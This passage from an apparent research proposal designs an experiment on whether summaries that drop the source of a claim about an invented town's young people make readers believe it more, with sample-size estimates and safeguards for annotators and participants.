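
- Did the text report somebody's view or state a fact?
- How likely is the claim to be true, from 0 to 100?
- Out of 100 young people in Northtown, how many don't want to work?

The first two answers help test the third link in the chain, where a reader takes an opinion as fact, and the estimated share helps test the fourth, where a belief about the group grows stronger. A week later, participants would answer the last two questions again and say where they had read the claim and who made it. This would show whether attribution still protects readers after they have forgotten who made the claim. Half of the participants should answer only after the week, because answering once may fix an opinion in memory.

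Suppose the average estimates are 45 for the bare generic, 35 for the attributed generic, 22 for the bare number and 20 for the attributed number. Dropping the name then raises the estimate by 10 points for the generic and 2 for the number. In this invented case, a summariser that can't keep the name would do most good by keeping the number, which lowers the estimate from 45 to 22.

Comparing summary readers with the control group, who read the column, shows how much the summary changes the view people would have formed from the column. It doesn't show whether the column itself changes people's views, so another group should read something unrelated and answer the same questions.

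If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point effect of attribution takes about 200 people in each of the four summary groups. Another 200 would read the column and 200 the unrelated text, so 1,200 people need to complete the study. If a quarter don't return after a week, it needs to start with 1,600. Testing whether attribution matters 5 points more for generics than for numbers would take four times as many people per group. The researchers should also use dozens of claims about different invented towns, because a result for one claim might not hold for others.

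### Protecting annotators and participants

Both studies would expose people to prejudice. Davani and colleagues warn that their dataset contains many harmful generalisations and may distress some people. Annotators in an audit of real columns might read hundreds of these in a day, some about groups they belong to. They should know this before they agree to take part. They should also work in short sessions and be able to skip any item without losing pay.

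Columns and reader comments may also contain slurs. The researchers can replace a slur with a neutral name for the group before annotators see it, since the annotators are judging whether the summary attributes the claim to its source. But a summariser may have softened the slur, which would change readers' impression of the writer. A program should therefore compare the unedited texts and record any slur that the summary kept or removed.

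The reader experiment involves giving people an unfounded claim about a group and leaving it uncorrected for a week. Even without slurs, this would be hard to justify if the group were real. Using an invented town avoids most of the harm but probably exaggerates the effect, because participants have no earlier beliefs about the place. A follow-up could use a real group and a mild, favourable claim, such as that people from a certain region are good cooks. In both versions, the researchers should tell participants at the end that the claim was made up, and email the same explanation to anyone who drops out during the week.
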